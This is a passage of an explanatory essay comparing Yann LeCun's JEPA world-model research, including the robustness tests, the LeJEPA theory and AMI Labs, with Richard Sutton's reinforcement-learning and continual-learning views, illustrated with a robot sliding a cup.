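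The researchers then changed the appearance of Push-T. They used different test conditions for this, under which the models did worse even before the appearance changed. PLDM in the table is another JEPA, and DINO-WM adds a predictor to an image encoder that other researchers had already trained.

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the disc | 12% | 8% | 18% |
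| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

A block's shape can change how it moves when pushed, but the background colour has no effect on the physics. A JEPA is supposed to leave out such details, yet changing the colour made most plans fail. *Flow-JEPA* (2026) reports the same weakness and reduces it with a different kind of predictor. *AdaJEPA* (2026) describes a model that keeps learning while in use, which nearly doubled its success with block shapes it hadn't seen in training. The weakness may therefore be fixable, but predicting in a representation doesn't by itself make that representation abstract.

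If two numbers, such as the angles of a robot's joints, determine what a camera sees, an encoder that receives only the pictures would ideally recover those numbers. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved that LeJEPA recovers such hidden variables, up to a rotation or reflection, if they are independent and Gaussian and drift randomly over time. A plan that is best in the learned representation is then also best in the real world, provided that the cost function doesn't depend on the rotation.

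The proof relies on how well a variable predicts its own next value. If a hidden variable has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value, the correlation is only 0.9² = 0.81 for a quadratic distortion of the variable and 0.9³ = 0.73 for a cubic one. LeJEPA's training rewards representations that change little from one moment to the next, so it favors the undistorted variable.

Klindt and colleagues also proved that, within the class of worlds they studied, the guarantee holds only for Gaussian variables. They tested this on a simulated arm with two joints. The joint angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the representation when they were drawn from a Gaussian distribution, but never more than 50% when they came from recordings of the arm pursuing goals. Goal-directed movement keeps returning the arm to the same few positions, so the researchers recommend training on something closer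 to random exploration. This poses a difficulty for a programme built on internet video, because most of that video shows people acting with a purpose.

The theorem also covers only the state of the world, not the effects of actions. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) extends the theory to models that include actions, under further assumptions.

### Rival approaches

Other companies build world models that generate images, which LeCun considers a dead end. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that works with text, images, video and 3D scenes. The model can produce up to a minute of video as the camera moves through a scene, and World Labs says its performance improves with more computing power. When OpenAI presented its video generator Sora in 2024, LeCun replied that producing realistic video doesn't show that a system understands the physical world. A generator can make a convincing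 video of a falling glass without being able to predict how hard a robot can push the glass without knocking it over.

Assran and colleagues tested this with Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each robot action, even though it considered a tenth as many candidate actions as V-JEPA 2, and it never completed a pick-and-place task. The results support LeCun's argument about planning, although Meta's researchers ran the comparison and video generators have improved since.

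A model trained to generate pixels can still plan in an abstract space. The Dreamer models learn a compact representation by reconstructing images, then learn to act from sequences they predict within that representation. One of them learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. LeCun may still be right that generative training wastes effort on detail, but the claim that it cannot produce a useful world model is too strong.

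Another approach starts from a language model that can interpret images and trains it to output robot movements as tokens, as Google DeepMind did with RT-2 in 2023. The robot can then use what the model learned from the web, for example to recognise an object that never appeared in its robot training. It acts without first predicting the result, which LeCun objects to. A fair comparison with JEPA would give both the same robot, tasks and demonstrations, and include situations that neither was trained on.

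### AMI Labs and the missing hierarchy

In March 2026 LeCun's company, AMI Labs, announced that it had raised $1.03 billion to pursue his approach, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). LeCun is its executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun runs it from Paris. The company had no product in early June. In September Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). LeCun signed the two May papers on LeJEPA and stable-worldmodel as a professor at New York University, so they show little about what the company has built.

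None of these experiments tests hierarchical planning, which LeCun considers essential. His example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. At ten muscle commands a second, a ten-hour journey takes 360,000 commands, and nobody could plan them all in advance. A traveller decides to go to the airport and catch a plane, then works out how to get a taxi, and only then how to stand up and walk to the door. LeCun wants to stack JEPAs so that they plan in the same way. The top one would predict far ahead in little detail, and each state in its plan would become a goal for the level below.

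LeCun's 2022 paper calls hierarchical planning "a difficult topic with few solutions", and his 2024 slides listed training a hierarchical planner on toy problems as work in progress. In the V-JEPA 2 experiments, the researchers broke the longer tasks into stages and gave the robot a picture of each one, whereas a hierarchical planner would have to find the stages on its own.

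## Where do LeCun and Sutton agree, and where do they part?

LeCun and Richard Sutton both want machines that pursue goals and can predict the effects of their actions. LeCun expects a machine to learn most of this by watching, while Sutton expects it to learn by acting. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that methods which improve with more computing power, such as search and learning, repeatedly beat methods that rely on human knowledge.

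### Sutton's argument against language models

Sutton set out his view in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (Patel, 2025). He said a world model would let a system predict what will happen, but language models can only predict "what a person would say". When Patel suggested that they have a goal, predicting the next token, Sutton answered, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." In pretraining, the model's guess doesn't change the next token in the text, whereas a chess player's move changes the next position.

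Sutton also said that without a goal there is "no right thing to say", so one reply can be more likely than another but not better. For the same reason, he rejected the idea that pretraining gives a model prior knowledge that RL can build on. Prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, and he thinks pretraining provides no truth for a guess to match.

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) argued that imitation is RL with episodes one token long. The two are mathematically close. Suppose a model draws a token and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected reward is p, the probability it gave to the right token. Pretraining raises log p and this kind of RL raises p, so both increase the probability of the right token. But a model can't learn from one-token episodes to accept a loss now for a gain later, which is the problem RL exists to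 solve.

Patel also pointed out in the interview that a language model can be asked to predict a user's reply. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but said the model would not change if the user then replied differently. LeCun instead requires a system to use its predictions to choose actions. The robot arms that ran on V-JEPA 2 did this, but they planned with a model whose parameters were fixed, so it did not learn from wrong predictions as Sutton requires.

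LeCun and Sutton also mean different things by "goal". Sutton accepted that models trained with RL to solve mathematics problems "can have a goal to find the proof". By LeCun's definition, such a model still has no objective because it does not minimise anything while generating text.

### Two designs with nearly the same parts

Sutton described an agent with four parts, and each of them has a counterpart among LeCun's six modules.

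| Job | Sutton | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the current situation | Perception | Perception |
| Choose an action | Policy | Actor |
| Predict how well things will go | Value function | Critic |
| Predict what an action will do | Transition model | World model |
| Define what is good or bad | Reward | Intrinsic cost |

Sutton told Patel that his agent's transition model is "not learned from reward." The agent acts, sees what happens and corrects its prediction. This is self-supervised learning by LeCun's definition, except that the agent's own actions produce the data.

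LeCun's critic, in turn, works much like a value function. In LeCun's 2022 paper, the critic, TC, learns to predict the intrinsic cost, IC, of a later state from an earlier state s by reducing the error

‖IC(s[t+δ]) − TC(s[t])‖²

where δ is the delay. Reward is cost with the sign reversed, so a critic that predicts high costs corresponds to a value function that predicts low rewards. LeCun notes that RL researchers train their critics in a similar way.

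Both also use travel as an example. LeCun's planner has to get from New York to Paris, and Sutton told Patel that his idea of how he had travelled from California to Edmonton was a transition model. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Sutton called it "extremely narrow" to treat world models as simulators of low-level physics, according to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡含嫣, 2026). He wants a model that can answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" This criticism applies more to companies that generate video than to LeCun, who also wants his models to leave out most physical detail.

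Both also reject training on synthetic data, which is generated by programs or other models. Sutton calls it "a big mistake". On the podcast *EP20* in December 2025, LeCun dismissed a plan to reach superintelligence with more synthetic data and "new tweaks on RL".

### One robot and one cup

Suppose a robot has to slide a cup to a mark on a table.

LeCun's robot plans each push with a world model learned mostly from video, and its objective is to minimise the squared distance between the cup and the mark. If a full cup stops 3 cm short, the robot detects this and plans another push. But its world model still underestimates the push a full cup needs, so it will make the same mistake with the next one. In his 2024 slides, LeCun advised researchers to abandon RL in favour of model-predictive control, and to use RL only for such failures, when a plan doesn't lead to the predicted outcome, "to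 adjust the world model or the critic".

Sutton's robot tries things and receives a reward of 1 when the cup reaches the mark. It doesn't have to wait for that reward to learn, because of a method called temporal difference learning, which Sutton developed. After each step, the robot computes

error = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received, and V(s) and V(s′) are the values it gave to its situation before and after the step. Say the robot rates its chance of success at 0.3 before it touches the cup and 0.7 once it has a firm hold. The reward so far is 0, so the error is +0.4, and the robot becomes more likely to grip the cup that way again. If the cup then slips and the estimate falls to 0.2, the error is −0.5 and the robot becomes less likely to repeat whatever caused the slip. Meanwhile its transition model learns from the camera and the force sensors that full cups are harder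 to move. The price is a lot of failed attempts, and probably some broken cups. Sutton expects people to pay it only once, since they can copy what one machine has learned into the next.

LeCun's planner has access to the cost function, so before it moves it can calculate that 2 cm from the mark is better than 3 cm, even if the cup has never been in either place. Dawid and LeCun name this as a difference from RL, in which the environment supplies the reward and the agent has to act to discover it. If the reward is 0 everywhere except at the mark, it gives the robot no guidance until the cup first reaches the mark.

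The gap narrows with experience, because Sutton's transition model also learns to predict reward. LeCun's advantage also depends on someone being able to write the cost as a formula. If the robot's job is to leave a patient comfortable, engineers would have to train the cost function on people's reactions, which comes close to learning from reward. Sutton has no answer to Steven Byrnes's objection that somebody must specify the machine's goals. He told Patel that the reward function is "arbitrary" and gave the examples of winning for a chess player and nuts for a squirrel.

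### Is reward enough?

"Reward is Enough", a 2021 paper by Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, proposes that every ability we associate with intelligence, including perception and language, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. In "Reward is not enough", Glukhov (2022) objected that reward maximisation cannot explain many of those abilities, such as knowledge, language and imitation.

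LeCun gave a section of his 2022 paper the heading "Reward is not enough", but his argument there was a narrower one about how an agent learns its world model. If the agent learned the model from rewards, it would need an enormous number of trials, because each reward is a single number and carries little information. If it learned by predicting what it observes, most of its parameters would be trained without reward, which would then play "a relatively minor role".

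LeCun had long made the same point by comparing learning to a cake, and Dawid and LeCun estimate how much information each part provides. Self-supervised learning is the cake itself and provides millions of bits per sample. Supervised learning, in which people label the right answers, is the icing and provides 10 to 10,000 bits per sample. RL is the cherry on top and provides a few bits for some samples. The cup example shows why RL provides so little. If the robot succeeds half the time, learning whether an attempt worked gives it one bit. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average falls to 0.08 bits per attempt, while the camera records millions of bits in the same few seconds.

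Patel raised a similar worry with Sutton, asking whether an agent could learn a whole job from so little signal. Sutton replied, "We don't just learn from the reward. We learn from all the data." He called reward "a small, crucial part" of what the transition model learns. The cake analogy is therefore a strong argument against RL without a world model, but Sutton's agent has a world model. The two men agree on what trains most of the parameters. The 2021 hypothesis is compatible with this because it concerns what an agent's abilities are *for*.

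LeCun's cake analogy also covers only the quantity of information. Most of the bits in a video describe details such as leaves moving in the wind, which LeCun himself wants networks to discard. A single bit indicating whether the cup arrived may be more useful than all of those bits.

### What babies do

LeCun supports his view with a chart of when infants learn basic facts about the world. Dawid and LeCun write that infants learn between the second and sixth months that hidden objects still exist and that solid objects can't pass through each other, and begin to understand gravity at around ten months. Infants can't walk yet at these ages and can hardly handle anything in the early months, so LeCun concludes that they learn mostly by observation.

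Sutton also uses babies as an example, but he describes them "waving their hands around and moving their eyes around". According to *图灵奖得主重磅发言* (Dale, 2026), he showed a video of a baby playing with toys in Shanghai to argue that a baby has no fixed dataset and that its behaviour determines what data it gets. He also insists that no one can show a child which muscles to move. When Patel objected that children copy the sounds their mothers make, Sutton answered that a child may want to make the same sound but has to discover for itself how.

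LeCun and Sutton disagree partly about whether looking counts as acting. A baby that turns its head to follow a ball is both observing, as LeCun says, and choosing its own data, as Sutton says.

A 1963 experiment on kittens separates the two better. The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day in a carousel. In each pair, one kitten walked and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to put out their paws before touching a surface and to avoid a steep drop. The carried kittens learned to do so only after they had spent some time moving freely. Seeing alone was not enough for them to learn to guide their movements by sight, but the experiment didn't test whether they had learned how objects behave.

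The machine results support the same conclusion. V-JEPA learned about hidden objects from video alone, but V-JEPA 2 needed robot data to learn what its own arm would do. It needed very little, which favours LeCun. On the other hand, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero's theorem suggests training on movement that is close to random, and a baby waving its arms is a better source of that than videos of adults carrying out tasks.

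### Learning that never stops

Sutton disagrees most deeply with the rest of the field about what happens after training. In July 2026 he left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's AI company (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning for as long as they run.

In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two describe their "big world hypothesis", which says that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. Two equally complex machines, for example, can't hold complete models of each other. Every model is therefore a rough approximation, and an agent does best with one that fits the part of the world it is in. Nobody can fully prepare that model in advance. A new employee, for instance, has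 to learn what a particular client likes, even if they already know what clients like on average.

A language model can pick up a client's tastes from its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. Javed accepts that the prompt can hold some knowledge, but thinks this is not enough. He points to people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk. They learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. He is probably right about skills, since it is hard to imagine a written note that would teach someone this. For facts and preferences, a note in the prompt may work just as well as changing the parameters.

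Networks that learn from one example at a time tend to lose what they learned earlier. Sutton calls this problem "totally curable". He wants each parameter to have its own learning rate, so that most parameters barely change with each new example, and he wants the network to keep adding new, randomly set units that it can use. Javed adds that a network would have to train this way from the start, so engineers couldn't simply add the method to an existing language model.

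LeCun also allows for an agent that keeps learning as it acts. His 2022 paper describes an agent that compares each prediction with what it then observes and adjusts its world model, but this step is optional. In 2024 he advised using RL only when a plan fails. If the world is as big as Sutton thinks, plans will constantly fail in small ways, and agents will routinely need the learning that LeCun treats as an exception.

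Neither has solved the problem of choosing subgoals. LeCun leaves it to the configurator, which he calls the "most mysterious" part of his design. In Sutton's proposed architecture, OaK (for "options and knowledge"), the agent sets its own subproblems. For each feature of the world that matters to it, the agent learns a skill for bringing that feature about. Sutton admitted in Shanghai that nobody can build this yet and said that human-level AI might take five, ten or even twenty years.

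### Systems that combine the two

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he knew of no system that had learned a model and then planned with it, though he granted that one might exist. V-JEPA 2 is such a system. Javed's version of the claim, that no system does this with abstractions it discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap published in September 2025, mixes the two approaches more thoroughly. They trained a world model on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play in Minecraft. The model learned most of what the controls do from only about 100 hours that included the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The agent first imitated the players, then practised inside the world model with RL. Without having played the real game, it could find diamonds there, which takes more than 20,000 actions, but it succeeded in under 1% of attempts.

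Dreamer 4 supports LeCun in that only a small share of its recordings included actions and its agent could practise without touching the real game. But RL was the final stage of training and improved on imitation alone, so it did more than repair failed plans. Dreamer 4 also learned its representation by reconstructing images, which LeCun advises against, and it never learned from its own experience, as Sutton thinks an agent must.

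RL on language models tests Sutton's claim that pretraining on human text is the wrong place to start. His favourite evidence is AlphaZero, which learned Go without any human games and beat earlier programs that had used them. But in Go, even two players who move at random produce a winner, so there is always a reward to learn from. An untrained language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing one particular 20-token answer on each attempt, so RL would effectively never have a success to reinforce. A pretrained model that gets the answer once in fifty attempts can improve quickly.

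Sutton's own recent example fits this pattern, since it started with human data. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), he and Silver argued that AI has nearly used up human data and that agents will now learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. They cited AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, which began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated a hundred million more through RL, so almost all of the proofs came from experience. Sutton cited it again in Shanghai, according to *强化学习之父* (金叶子, 2026).

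The role of RL, the cherry in LeCun's cake analogy, has also grown. In an interview summarised in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that companies now use more computing power for RL than for pretraining, though he gave Twitter as his source. He added that RL yields relatively little learning for the computing power it uses, as one would expect from LeCun's figures. Even so, that small amount of learning helped models go from imitating mathematical text to proving theorems.

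In 2026 Sutton and Javed put less weight on how a system starts. Sutton said there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge", and Javed said, "We can do as much pre-training as we want." They object to freezing the model afterwards. To test that objection, researchers could give two copies of a model the same job for a few months, let one keep updating its parameters and the other only take notes, and compare their performance.
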